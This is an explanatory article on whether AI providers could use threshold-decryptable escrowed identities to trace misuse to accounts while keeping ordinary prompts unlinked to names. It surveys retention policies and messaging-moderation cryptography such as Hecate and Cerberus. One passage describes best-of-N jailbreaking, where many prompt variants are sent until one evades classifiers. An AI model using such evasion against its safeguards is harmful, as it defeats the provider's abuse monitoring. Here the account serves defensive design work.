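# Escrowed identity for misuse reports on AI services: can a provider trace abuse to an account without tying ordinary prompts to names?

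## What an AI provider sees today, and what escrowed identity would change

Escrowed identity is an encrypted record of a sender's identity, attached to a message, that appointed moderators can decrypt only if a set number of them agree. Cryptographers devised it for encrypted messaging, where the platform cannot read users' messages and so has trouble policing them. Moderators can decrypt the identity only after a recipient reports the message as abusive, so the senders of unreported messages stay hidden. It is an open question whether a company that runs an AI model on its own servers could use this arrangement to trace serious misuse to an account without connecting ordinary users' prompts to their names.

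An AI provider could adopt the encryption and the vote used in chat with modest changes, but not the reporting step. The recipient of an abusive chat message can complain, whereas someone who gets an AI model's help with a fraud has no reason to. The provider therefore has to look for misuse itself. Some misuse is visible only across many requests from one customer, so detecting it conflicts with hiding which requests came from the same person. People can also be identified by the subject and style of their prompts, as well as by names in them. Escrowed identity can prevent any one employee or company from deciding alone to connect a prompt with a person, but it cannot keep the prompt itself confidential.

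### Accounts, keys and requests

A hosted AI model runs on the provider's machines. The customer's prompt travels over an encrypted internet connection to the provider's server, which decrypts it, runs the model, and sends the reply back the same way. A prompt and its reply together make up a request. A person who uses ChatGPT or Claude in a browser usually logs in to an account first. A program that uses the same models through an API (an interface through which one piece of software calls another) sends a key with each request, a long secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to bill.

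The provider of a consumer chat account knows a good deal about its holder. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collects names, contact details, dates of birth and payment information, along with IP addresses, device identifiers and the times of requests, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, new ChatGPT users no longer have to give a phone number, though developers still need one to create their first API key.

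Misuse through a business account is harder to trace to a person. Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework app on an API. Ten thousand pupils type the prompts, but every request reaches the provider under the company's key. Unless the company attaches an identifier for each pupil, such as a hashed one, the provider can trace misuse only to the company. OpenAI makes business customers on its most private contracts responsible for keeping their own users within its rules. Anyone who builds an escrow scheme therefore has to decide early whether to encrypt the reseller's identity or the end user's.

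### What providers keep, and who reads it

Providers run requests through classifiers, which are programs that score a prompt or a reply for signs of misuse. They also keep copies for a period that depends on the product, the model and whether a classifier raised a flag. OpenAI lists its retention periods in its privacy policy and API documentation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists its periods for consumers in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* It has a separate rule for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. By late 2026 these included every version of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

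| Service | Ordinary prompts and replies | After a flag or a ban |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | longer, with no fixed limit |
| OpenAI API | up to 30 days | longer where the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to protect its services or prevent harm |
| Claude, consumer plans | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
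| Claude API, Covered Models | 30 days | up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Claude API, other models | at most 30 days | up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how long it keeps ordinary requests to its other models. In June 2026 the company said that deletion within 30 days was standard for its API. By November it stated in *API and data retention* that it does not retain conversation content by default except for Covered Models, although its settings menu still labelled 30-day retention "standard". As of May 2026, Google kept prompts and replies from its Gemini API for 55 days to help it monitor abuse. On its cloud platform, Google keeps logs of requests to certain other companies' models, which it classes as "Advanced AI", for up to 30 days.

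Employees can read some of this material. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations with these models by default. An automated flag can give a small set of approved reviewers access to a conversation, and each access goes into a log they cannot suppress or alter. Google lets authorised employees assess flagged API content and confirm or correct the classifier's verdict. It may also use human reviewers in its Gemini chat app to protect its users and the public, even when a user has switched off the setting that saves activity (Google, 2026).

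Businesses that cannot accept such copies can ask for a zero-retention contract, under which the provider stores neither the prompt nor the reply after sending the reply. OpenAI and Anthropic grant these case by case. Consumers cannot get one. Anthropic excludes its consumer plans, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that ChatGPT's consumer plans are excluded too. Even under these contracts, Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI keeps for manual review any images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

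In June 2026 Anthropic made the largest exception to zero retention by withdrawing it from Covered Models. Its reason, which bears directly on any escrow design, was that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each looks unremarkable alone. Customers objected, and many declined to use Fable 5, according to the newsletter The Batch in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

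Both companies then announced a compromise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related requests together and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. Anthropic's version, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and sends flags to the customer's reviewers. It was due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026, and eligible customers can have temporary zero retention in the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. As of November 2026, OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention on particular models from a particular customer where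 it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every customer for an identity document. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for one for access to certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, and as part of other safety or compliance measures. The customer shows a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them there when needed, for example to review an appeal. A policy change that took effect in July 2026 covers a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Separately, a user who shows signs of being under 18 must prove their age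 through another firm, Yoti, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*.

OpenAI may require proof of identity, business registration or both before a customer can use certain products or models. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organisation, and a customer who fails the check keeps their existing access. Escrow can reveal only what the provider has collected about a customer. A reveal (the decryption of an escrowed identity) identifies an account, so reviewers learn very little if the customer opened it with a throwaway email address.

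### Three things that "private" can mean

One promise a provider could make is that nobody reads the prompt. Cryptographers know how to compute on text that stays encrypted throughout, and chip makers sell enclaves, hardware-protected parts of a server whose operator cannot read the data inside. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) judge that such methods either need too much computation for normal use or are too closely tied to particular models and providers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer businesses a weaker promise, that only software, and no employee, reads the prompt. The Batch makes this point about both companies' new schemes, and adds that neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company says it cannot see.

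Several start-ups instead promise that nobody knows who the customer is, using anonymising proxies. The user buys credit from the proxy, which strips the internet address and other identifying data from each prompt before forwarding it to the provider. The provider reads the prompt but sees only the proxy as its customer. Pham and colleagues note that the user has to trust, without formal proof, that the proxy does not mishandle the prompts. If someone uses the proxy to plan a crime, the provider has only the proxy to ask.

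The last promise is that nobody can connect customers to their prompts. A provider could hold a passport scan for every customer and read every prompt, and still be unable to tell which customer wrote which prompt. It would know that Maria Lopez has an account and that somebody asked last night how to leave a violent husband, but not whether she was the one who asked.

Escrowed identity protects only the connection between an account and a name. If Maria signs her prompt, or describes her street and her job, the encryption around her account does not hide who she is. Her prompts may identify her even without such details: Pham and colleagues matched some anonymised conversations to the people who wrote them by comparing them with earlier chats whose writers were known. Hiding names also does not guarantee unlinkability, which means that the provider cannot tell whether two requests came from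 the same account. A provider looking for best-of-N attacks would much prefer a design that hides names but lets it link requests.

In this respect, the industry has been moving in the opposite direction from escrow. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards hide content from the provider's staff, who still know which business they are serving, whereas an escrow scheme would leave the content readable and hide whose it is. A provider could in principle use both, but one does not substitute for the other, and consumers currently get neither.

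### The cryptography in brief

Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of moderation in encrypted services, define end-to-end encryption by three properties: the operator of the channel cannot read the message, the receiver can detect any change to it, and the two ends of the conversation can confirm each other's identity. In a chat app the platform is the channel, but in a hosted AI service the provider is one of the ends, since the model needs the text to answer it. Encrypting the connection therefore keeps out the network operator, but the provider can still read everything.

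Scheffler and Mayer define deniability to mean that no group of parties, even one that includes the receiver, can prove that a given sender sent a given message. Chat apps typically provide it with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag that authenticates the message. The receiver knows they did not write the message themselves, so the tag convinces them that the sender did. It does not prove this to an outsider, because the receiver could have computed the same tag. For a user of an AI service, deniability would mean that someone who stole the provider's logs could not use them to prove which prompts the user sent.

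A blind signature is a signature on something the signer cannot see. In the classic version, based on RSA, the provider publishes a large number *N* and an exponent *e*, and keeps secret a second exponent *d* that undoes *e*. The user's software turns a random token into a number *t*, picks a random number *r*, and sends the provider *t·rᵉ*, with all arithmetic modulo *N*. The provider checks that the account is in good standing, raises this number to the power *d*, and returns the result, *tᵈ·r*. The software divides by *r* to get *tᵈ*, a valid signature on a token the provider has never seen. When the user later spends the token on a prompt, the provider can tell that an approved customer sent it, but not which one. Blind signatures alone hide a fraudster's identity as well as anyone else's, a problem escrowed identity tries to fix.

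A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Escrow needs one because the provider cannot read the encrypted identity sent with a request. The user's software could have encrypted gibberish or someone else's account number. With a zero-knowledge proof, the software can show that the encrypted identity belongs to the registered account making the request, without revealing which account that is.

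The key that decrypts escrowed identities is split among *n* appointed reviewers, who each hold one share. Any *k* of them, called a quorum, can together decrypt an identity, but fewer than *k* cannot. With five reviewers and a quorum of three, two corrupt reviewers cannot expose anyone by themselves, and if two reviewers refuse to take part, the other three can still decrypt an identity.

### Five tests for a design

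A scheme for AI services has to do five things at once:

1. Nobody can tie an ordinary prompt to a name.
2. Reviewers can trace misuse to an account.
3. No single party can carry out a reveal.
4. Nobody can frame an innocent account.
5. Every reveal leaves a record.

Today's consumer services can trace abuse to an account, but they don't keep ordinary prompts separate from users' identities, because the provider holds account details and conversations together for all users, flagged or not. The provider can also link a user to a prompt without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's limits on who may open a conversation do restrain its employees, but Anthropic sets them and could change them. OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to share personal data with the authorities, among others, if it finds a breach of its terms "in our sole discretion". Under an escrow scheme, the provider would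 have to persuade people it does not control before it could identify a user, so their independence would matter a great deal.

A customer can be framed in two ways. First, the provider or a group of reviewers might forge a request and attribute it to the customer. A well-built scheme can rule this out with cryptography, by making the evidence depend on a secret that only the customer's device holds. However, that evidence also threatens deniability, since whatever convinces the reviewers may convince a newspaper as well. Second, someone might steal the customer's credentials. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers. A thief with a working key would produce valid escrowed identities, all of them the victim's, so a reveal can identify only the account that sent a request, not the person using it.

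The closest existing record is Anthropic's access log for Covered Models. Reviewers cannot tamper with it, and eligible business customers can add their own audit logs, but individual users have no comparable way to learn that somebody opened their chat. Scheffler and Mayer treat transparency as a separate stage of moderation, in which users can verify that a system works as its operator describes and can contest what it does to them. A reveal would therefore need a log that people outside the provider can check and that reviewers cannot bypass by secretly decrypting an identity. Preventing such a bypass is hard because any *k* people who hold shares of a key can meet privately and use them.

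## How encrypted messaging reveals a sender after a report and a vote

A person who receives a threat in an encrypted chat can forward it to the platform, but the platform carried only ciphertext, so it cannot tell whether the sender wrote the threat or the complainant made it up. An ordinary digital signature would prove who wrote the message, but it would also remove the sender's deniability, because the recipient could post the signed message anywhere and everyone could verify it. Cryptographers have therefore looked for evidence that convinces only a moderator (the messaging papers' word for a reviewer). Their first solution requires the platform to know who sent each message. Later designs hide the sender from the platform too, and one of them, Cerberus, requires several moderators to agree before anyone learns a name.

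### Message franking

Facebook introduced message franking in 2016 for an encrypted mode of its Messenger app. It uses HMAC, a standard function that computes tags only someone with the secret key can make or check.

Suppose Alice writes to Bob. In the scheme that Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) describes, Alice's phone picks a random 256-bit number and uses it as the key to compute a tag over her message. The phone sends the number inside the encrypted message and the tag outside it, where Facebook can see the tag but learns nothing about the text. Facebook then uses its own secret key to compute a second tag over the first tag, the identities of Alice and Bob, and the time. Bob's phone receives both tags, decrypts the message to get the random number, and recomputes the first tag. If the result does not match the first tag it received, the phone discards the message without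 displaying it.

To report Alice, Bob sends Facebook the message, the random number, the second tag and the details of who wrote to whom and when. Facebook recomputes both tags. If they match, Alice's device sent that message.

Two properties make such a report trustworthy. Receiver binding means that Bob cannot frame Alice for something she didn't send, because he would have to forge Facebook's tag or find a different message and number that produce the same first tag. Sender binding means that Alice cannot send Bob a message he can read but can't report, so Bob's phone doesn't show any message with a bad tag. Facebook's original handling of attachments lacked sender binding. Cryptographers found that a sender could transmit an abusive image that the recipient could see, but reporting it sent Facebook a different, harmless one.

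Outsiders cannot check the second tag because they do not have Facebook's key. Facebook could not prove anything by publishing the key either, because it could have used the key to compute a tag for any message.

Franking verifies one message at a time, so Bob can report Alice's furious reply and leave out what he wrote to provoke it. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) proposes a protocol in which clients also report the order in which they saw messages, so a moderator can check an exchange.

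The bigger limitation for hiding identities is that Facebook has to know Alice sent the message. It can put her identity into the second tag because it saw her send the message.

### Hiding the sender from the platform

The messaging app Signal's sealed sender feature delivers a message without showing Signal's server who sent it. Under franking, a server that can't see the sender could confirm only that somebody wrote to Bob. In *Asymmetric Message Franking*, Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues (2019) consider an obvious fix, having Alice include her name in the material she tags, but this fails because Charlie could include Alice's name just as easily.

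Tyagi and colleagues start from a designated-verifier signature, which only one chosen party can check. Anyone else must allow that it could be forged. If Alice makes the moderator the chosen verifier, she can still deny to the public that she wrote the message. But Bob's phone then can't check the signature, so Alice could attach an invalid one and avoid being held accountable for her messages. The researchers therefore add a second proof, addressed to Bob, that the moderator will accept the signature.

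The moderator's check uses a Diffie–Hellman triple, which consists of the numbers *gᵃ*, *gᵇ* and *gᵃᵇ*. The first two are public, but their exponents are secret. Anyone who knows *a* or *b* can easily compute the third, but computing it is infeasible for everyone else. The moderator accepts a signature if its numbers form such a triple, and Alice proves to Bob in zero knowledge that they do. Each proof also includes an alternative that another party could satisfy with a different secret, which lets the intended parties forge signatures.

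Rahalkar and Virgaonkar (2022), in *Content Moderation Schemes in End-to-End Encrypted Systems*, list three forging algorithms in the scheme, one for each kind of deniability:

- Anyone can produce a fake that fools people who hold none of the secret keys.
- Someone with Bob's key can produce a fake that fools others who have that key, so Alice can still deny a message after Bob's phone leaks.
- Someone with the moderator's key can produce a fake that fools even people who have the moderator's key.

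More deniability than this would undo the accountability. For instance, if Bob could make a fake that fooled the moderator, he could frame Alice. The third kind of deniability also creates a risk that matters outside chat, because a moderator who can forge perfectly can frame people. Alice is protected from a corrupt moderator because the moderator's evidence convinces nobody else, but that helps her little if the platform bans accounts on the moderator's word.

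The signature is less than 500 bytes, and the operations take under 10 milliseconds. Tyagi and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on Twitter's private messages, with an automated toxicity score to help judge the content. Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian have since reduced the moderator's computation for verifying a report sixfold and its communication sevenfold, in *Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging* (2026).

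### Hecate: identities encrypted in advance

*Hecate* (Issa, Alhaddad and Varia, 2022) moves most of the work to before a message is sent. Each user logs in to the moderator and collects a batch of single-use tokens. When the user later sends a message anonymously, their phone uses one. Cerberus builds directly on Hecate, where an encrypted identity first travels with the message.

The scheme uses XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. XORing a string with the same second string twice restores the original. The scheme also uses a hash function *H*, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint that in practice no other message shares.

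Issa (2022) gives the details in her doctoral thesis, *Towards secure computation for people*. The moderator encrypts Alice's identity with a key only it holds, and the result, *x₁*, looks random to everyone else. The moderator adds the time of issue and a fresh key pair for a single message, then signs the package. When Alice writes a message *m*, her phone computes *x₂ = x₁ ⊕ H(m)*, where *H(m)* is the message's fingerprint, and signs *x₂* with the one-time key. Bob's phone checks both signatures and that *x₁ ⊕ x₂* equals the fingerprint of the message it received. If any check fails, the phone drops the message. If Bob reports a message, the moderator repeats these checks and decrypts *x₁* to recover Alice's identity.

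Bob cannot move Alice's token to a different message, because a new message has a new fingerprint and needs a new *x₂*, which he can't sign without the one-time secret key. He also learns nothing from the token, even when the message reached him through other people. Forwarded messages keep the original sender's token, so a report identifies that sender, not the forwarders. Anyone who copies the text into a new message is treated as the sender of that message.

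Issa also deals with stolen phones. A thief who copies Alice's unused tokens could send messages that name her. In Hecate, the platform stamps each message with the time, without seeing its content or sender, and recipients' phones reject any message whose token is too old compared with the stamp, so the stolen tokens soon stop working. Alice can still be blamed for anything the thief created while in control of her phone. A provider that attached tokens to AI requests would have the same limit on how long a thief can use stolen tokens, and the same lack of protection while the thief controls the device.

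On a small rented Amazon server, Hecate took 38 microseconds to prepare a one-kilobyte message, compared with 6,339 microseconds for the scheme by Tyagi and colleagues. Checking a received message took about 200 microseconds, compared with 5,461 for the earlier scheme. When Issa and colleagues built Hecate into a Signal client, it added about one millisecond to a delivery that already took 36 milliseconds. The code is a prototype, and its web page includes a warning against trusting it with sensitive data.

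In *Abuse Reporting for Metadata-Hiding Communication Based on Secret Sharing*, Eskandarian objects that asymmetric franking and Hecate need either far more computation or fundamental changes to how a messaging system works. Judging by Issa's timings, computation is a minor concern for Hecate. But Hecate does change the architecture, because somebody has to issue tokens to every user before they can send anything. An AI company already issues credentials to its customers, so it would have less to rebuild.

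In Hecate, one moderator alone can decrypt the identity on any token a recipient hands over, whether or not the message was abusive. Issa lists reports of harmless messages among the scheme's limitations.

### Cerberus: a vote before the reveal

Pattison and Hopper (2023) address this with a quorum of *k* out of *n* moderators. They described the design, called Cerberus, in *Committee Moderation on Encrypted Messaging Platforms*, a two-page poster at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

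Each moderator holds a share of the decryption key, created with Shamir's secret sharing. The key *s* is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1, and moderator number *i* receives the polynomial's value at *i*, written *sᵢ*. Any *k* shares determine the polynomial and therefore the key. When *k* = 2, the polynomial is a straight line, so one share isn't enough to determine it but two are. The matching public key is *pk = gˢ*, where *g* is a fixed public element of a large finite group.

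Pattison and Hopper create a token for a user with identity *id* as follows:

1. Generate a random number *r* and a one-time key pair.
2. Encrypt the identity as *x₁ = (gʳ, id ⊕ H(pkʳ))*. Call the two parts *c₁* and *c₂*.
3. Put *x₁* into a token and ask every moderator to sign it, sending *r* along with the request.
4. Each moderator uses *r* to check that *x₁* really encrypts this user's identity, and returns a share of a signature.
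5. Once enough shares arrive, combine them into one ordinary signature.

This is Elgamal encryption. The masking element *pkʳ* hides the identity. Someone who knows *r* can compute it by raising the public key to the power *r*, and someone who knows *s* can compute it by raising *c₁* to the power *s*, because *(gˢ)ʳ* and *(gʳ)ˢ* are equal. No moderator knows *s*, so the moderators have to compute *c₁ˢ* jointly.

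From there the message travels as it would in Hecate. To report it, the recipient sends the message and its token to all *n* moderators. Each one checks the token, reads the message and makes up their own mind. A moderator who favours a reveal returns a decryption share, *dᵢ = c₁^sᵢ*, and one who opposes it doesn't respond. With *k* shares in hand, it is possible to compute

*id = H(∏ dᵢ^λᵢ) ⊕ c₂*,

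where each exponent *λᵢ* is a Lagrange coefficient, the product of *j / (j − i)* over all the other moderators *j* who voted. These coefficients are the weights that turn points on the polynomial into its value at zero. (The poster's prose once asks for "more than k" shares, but the algorithm needs exactly *k*.)

The moderators never assemble *s* itself. Their shares open one token, and the next reported message needs a fresh vote.

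### A vote with small numbers

Suppose there are three moderators, any two of whom are enough to reveal a sender. All multiplication is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Let *g* = 2. The powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, since 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11.

Let the secret be 7 and the line 7 + 3*x*. Moderator 1 gets 10, moderator 2 gets 2 (13 modulo 11), and moderator 3 gets 5 (16 modulo 11). The public key is 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23.

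The token's random number is *r* = 4, so *c₁* = 2⁴ = 16. The masking element is 13⁴, which leaves a remainder of 18. Suppose the hash of 18 is the bit string 1011 and the user's identity is 0110. Then *c₂* = 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101, and the token contains the pair (16, 1101).

A recipient reports the message. Moderators 1 and 3 find it abusive, and moderator 2 does not respond. Moderator 1 returns 16¹⁰, which is 13, and moderator 3 returns 16⁵, which is 6. The coefficient for moderator 1 is 3 / (3 − 1). Dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. The coefficient is therefore 3 × 6 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. For moderator 3 it is 1 / (1 − 3), which is −6, or 5 modulo 11.

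13⁷ leaves a remainder of 9, and 6⁵ leaves a remainder of 2. Multiplying the remainders gives 18, the masking element. Its hash is 1011, and 1101 ⊕ 1011 gives back 0110, the sender's identity.

Moderators 1 and 2 would also have reached 18, using different coefficients (2 and 10). Moderator 1 alone holds only one point. For each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one line passes through that point, so the share alone doesn't rule out any of them. Anyone could recover the secret from the public key in a group this small by trying all eleven exponents, but real systems use groups far too large for that.

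### Speed, cost and loose ends

Pattison and Hopper ran each party in its own Linux container and measured the end-to-end time of the two steps they had changed. Issa's timings for Hecate are shown alongside, but they were measured on different hardware and for a single moderator.

| Mean time in milliseconds | Hecate | Cerberus, 3 moderators | Cerberus, 5 | Cerberus, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating one token | 0.058 | 1.86 | 3.06 | 4.61 |
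| Handling one report | 0.204 | 0.626 | 0.904 | 1.18 |

Pattison and Hopper estimate that Cerberus is roughly 50 times slower than Hecate at creating tokens. They attribute this to slower hardware and to the checking and message-passing between moderators. Users collect tokens in advance, so they would rarely notice the delay. The times given for processing a report cover only the cryptography, not the minutes or days people will need to read the message and decide.

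Pattison and Hopper estimate that running Cerberus for all of WhatsApp would cost less than $100 a day, which looks too low. They extend a cost analysis of Hecate that, as it appears in Issa's thesis, contains an arithmetic error. Issa prices 10,000 tokens at 3.45 millionths of a dollar and concludes that 100 billion tokens, about one for each message WhatsApp carries in a day, would cost 35 cents. The correct figure is about $35. At 1.86 milliseconds each, 100 billion Cerberus tokens would take about 52,000 machine-hours, or about $1,100 at the rental price Issa used. Each of the three moderators needs machines, so the total might reach $3,000 a day, minus the cost of any time the machines spend waiting for one another. That is still only about three cents per million messages, so cost is no reason for a large company to reject the design.

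The poster does not specify who gathers the decryption shares. If the shares go back to the person who reported the message, someone who reported a forwarded message would learn who first sent it. Hecate hides that from recipients.

The algorithm also doesn't check that each decryption share is correct. If a moderator returns a wrong number, the recovered identity is gibberish, and the others can't tell whose share was bad. If identities are short, such as unpadded 32-bit account numbers, a dishonest moderator who sees the other shares first could frame someone. They could try a few billion masking elements until one turned *c₂* into that person's account number, then send the share that produces that element. The standard remedy is for every moderator to attach a zero-knowledge proof that they used their real share.

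Such proofs would not stop a larger conspiracy. If enough moderators collude to sign a token, they can put any identity in it, generate the one-time key themselves and attach the token to a message they wrote. Hecate's lone moderator can do the same. Issa allows this on purpose because it gives users deniability if the moderator's keys leak. That may be a reasonable tradeoff in a chat app, but when a reveal leads to a closed account or a police referral, a customer might prefer evidence that the moderators could not have fabricated.

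*Threshold Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, by Christman and Eskandarian, divides a different key. It starts from Facebook's franking and gives moderators shares of the key that produces the second tag. A majority must then agree before anyone can verify a report and prove what someone wrote. The scheme doesn't hide who wrote the message, and the paper leaves hidden senders and actively malicious moderators to future work. Cerberus is the more useful starting point for an AI service, where the aim is to separate prompts from names.

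### A record that makes the vote unnecessary

Cerberus has a more serious weakness in step 4 of token creation, where every moderator receives the user's identity, the encrypted identity and the random number *r*. A moderator who keeps all three can identify the sender without a quorum.

In the small example, moderator 2 did not vote for a reveal. If that moderator wrote down *r* = 4 when the token was issued, they can compute 13⁴ = 18 on their own, hash it and recover the identity. They could also skip the arithmetic by keeping a table that matches each encrypted identity to a user. When a report arrives, they would look up the encrypted identity from its token and find the sender. Since the recipient sends each report to all the moderators, every moderator has the chance to do this.

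The shortcut also works on unreported messages. A recipient has the token as soon as the message arrives and can pass it to one cooperative moderator, who looks up the sender without the other moderators knowing.

So the threshold of *k* constrains only moderators who delete their records, and nobody can verify that they have. Adding moderators makes this problem worse, even though it should make the system safer. A committee of seven has seven copies of the table, any of which an employee might copy or a hacker might steal. Cerberus adopted Hecate's way of issuing tokens, in which the issuer knows whose token it is, and added a promise that no single moderator can identify a sender. Hecate makes no such promise, because its single moderator is supposed to be able to decrypt.

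Pattison and Hopper do not address record-keeping by moderators. A fix must let the signers confirm that the encrypted identity is correct without seeing *r* or being able to recognise the token when it comes back.

### Waiting for several complaints

In all the designs so far, one complaint is enough to put a message before the moderators, or to expose its sender if there is only one moderator. *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging* (Bell and Eskandarian, 2024) gives an example of the danger. Someone sends a message with the time and place of a planned protest, and it spreads by forwarding. Any recipient who dislikes the protest can report the message, even if they have never had contact with the organiser, and the platform then learns who organised it.

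Several designs therefore wait until enough people have complained before identifying a message's source. The first was FACTS (Fuzzy Anonymous Complaint Tally System), by Liu and colleagues in 2022. Users' apps update a shared data structure that approximately counts the complaints about each message. When the count is high enough, any complainant can file a final report that identifies the source. Because the count is approximate, FACTS can expose the sender of a message that too few people reported, or that nobody did. It also lets one user complain repeatedly, and senders must identify themselves to get a token each time they write.

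Bell and Eskandarian replace the approximate count with an exact one. They split the work between the platform and an outside moderator. The platform sees who complains but not about which message, while the moderator sees how many complaints each message has received but not who made them. If a user reports the same message twice, both reports carry the same tag, so the moderator counts only one. When the total reaches the threshold, the moderator proves this to the platform, which can then recover the report. The extra computation takes well under a millisecond.

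Bell and Eskandarian acknowledge that the threshold can be bypassed. Any recipient who cooperates with the server operators can hand over the full report at once, without waiting for the count. A government that can compel the platform therefore needs to control only one phone in the protesters' group. If the platform and the moderator collude, one ordinary complaint is enough to identify the sender. Fake accounts are a further danger, since someone who controls ten accounts can meet a threshold of ten alone.

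*Threshold Reporting Protocol for Traceability in Anonymous Social Networks* (Blazy and Mallordy, 2025) describes a protocol that counts only complaints an authority has validated, so a crowd of false reports should not reveal a sender. The paper also gives a version based on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Cerberus uses Elgamal encryption, which would not withstand them, so anyone who had saved its tokens could eventually decrypt the identities without the moderators. This matters because the records may stay sensitive for decades.

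None of these counts would work for a hosted AI model, because a prompt has only one recipient, the provider. A rule that requires complaints from ten recipients would never be satisfied.

### Rules about which messages anyone may trace

In *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set three conditions that must be met before anyone can identify a sender: enough recipients must have reported the message, it must be on a blocklist kept by a body they call the regulator, and a moderator must have reviewed the case. They have in mind a regulator such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which supplies platforms with fingerprints of known child abuse images.

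The encryption enforces the order. The sender's phone encrypts her identity in three layers, one each for the regulator, moderator and platform. Each reporter submits only a share of the data needed for tracing, and once the platform has enough shares from different people, it can reassemble an encrypted report. The regulator can open that report only if the message is on its list. If so, it removes the first layer of encryption from the identity. The moderator reads the message and, if it agrees that the message is abusive, removes the second. The platform removes the last and looks up the account. To prevent either from substituting an innocent person's identity, the regulator and the moderator must also prove that they removed their layers honestly, a kind of check that Cerberus lacks.

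Wang and colleagues also avoid the issuance record, because no one who issues tokens sees the encrypted identity next to a name. A user registers once and receives a credential. Later she contacts the platform over an anonymous channel, proves that she holds a valid credential without showing whose it is, and gets a signed token. Her phone encrypts her identity only when she writes a message, and proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted identity matches the one behind the token.

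The regulator's list has to stay secret, since publishing it would spread the material. A dishonest regulator could therefore secretly add a political leaflet to it. The moderator's review is meant to catch this. It happens after the regulator's check, so the moderator sees only the messages that are about to be traced. Wang and colleagues claim that one honest participant among the platform, the regulator, the moderator and the recipients is enough to prevent abuse, even if all the others collude.

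The layered scheme requires all three institutions to act, so each has a veto. If a moderator loses its key, goes bankrupt or stops answering, no sender can be revealed, however serious the crime. Cerberus requires only *k* of its *n* committee members, so it can tolerate a few absences. However, any *k* corrupt members can expose anybody, whereas conspirators in the layered scheme would need every institution and enough willing recipients.

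The blocklist is the hardest part to apply to AI services because it works on messages that many people copy unchanged. A provider could use one for images that customers upload, but someone who asks a model for help with a fraud usually writes a prompt that no blocklist contains.

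## Attaching an encrypted account identity to an AI request

In an encrypted chat, the token that holds the sender's identity travels inside the message, and the platform sees it only if the recipient makes a report. An AI provider decrypts every request on arrival, so it would see every token. If the provider had also issued the tokens, it would have created each encrypted identity for a logged-in customer, and it would recognise the same string of bits when it arrived with a prompt. The provider could then link every request to a name without a vote or a decryption key.

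Outside moderators could issue the tokens instead, as in Cerberus, but any of them could keep a list of who received which token. In chat, such a list has limited use because the tokens are scattered across recipients' phones. An AI provider would have all the tokens in its logs, so one leaked list would be enough to link every request in the logs to a name.

The customer's software must therefore encrypt the identity again for every request, and the provider must be able to check the result without recognising it. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1990s.

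### What the customer's software sends

*U-Prove ID Escrow Extension* (Zaverucha, 2013) describes nearly everything needed to attach an encrypted identity to a request. U-Prove is a Microsoft system for anonymous credentials, which are signed statements that people can prove they hold without identifying themselves. In the extension, an issuer gives out credentials, a verifier checks them, and an auditor can decrypt the holder's identity. On an AI service, the provider would be both issuer and verifier, and the reviewers would hold shares of the auditor's key.

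As in Cerberus, *g* is a fixed public element of a large group and *pk* is the reviewers' public key. The adapted protocol has six steps:

1. At registration, the customer's software picks a random secret *u* and sends the provider *P = gᵘ*, from which nobody can feasibly work out *u*. The provider records *P* next to the customer's account.
2. The provider signs a credential that contains *u*. It signs blind, so it sees neither *u* nor the finished credential.
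3. For each request, the software picks a new random number *r* and encrypts *P* as the pair *E₁ = gʳ* and *E₂ = P·pkʳ*.
4. The software adds a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a credential signed by the provider, and that the secret in the credential is the one behind *E₂*. It mixes a hash of the prompt into this proof.
5. The provider checks the proof, runs the model, and stores the encrypted identity with the request.
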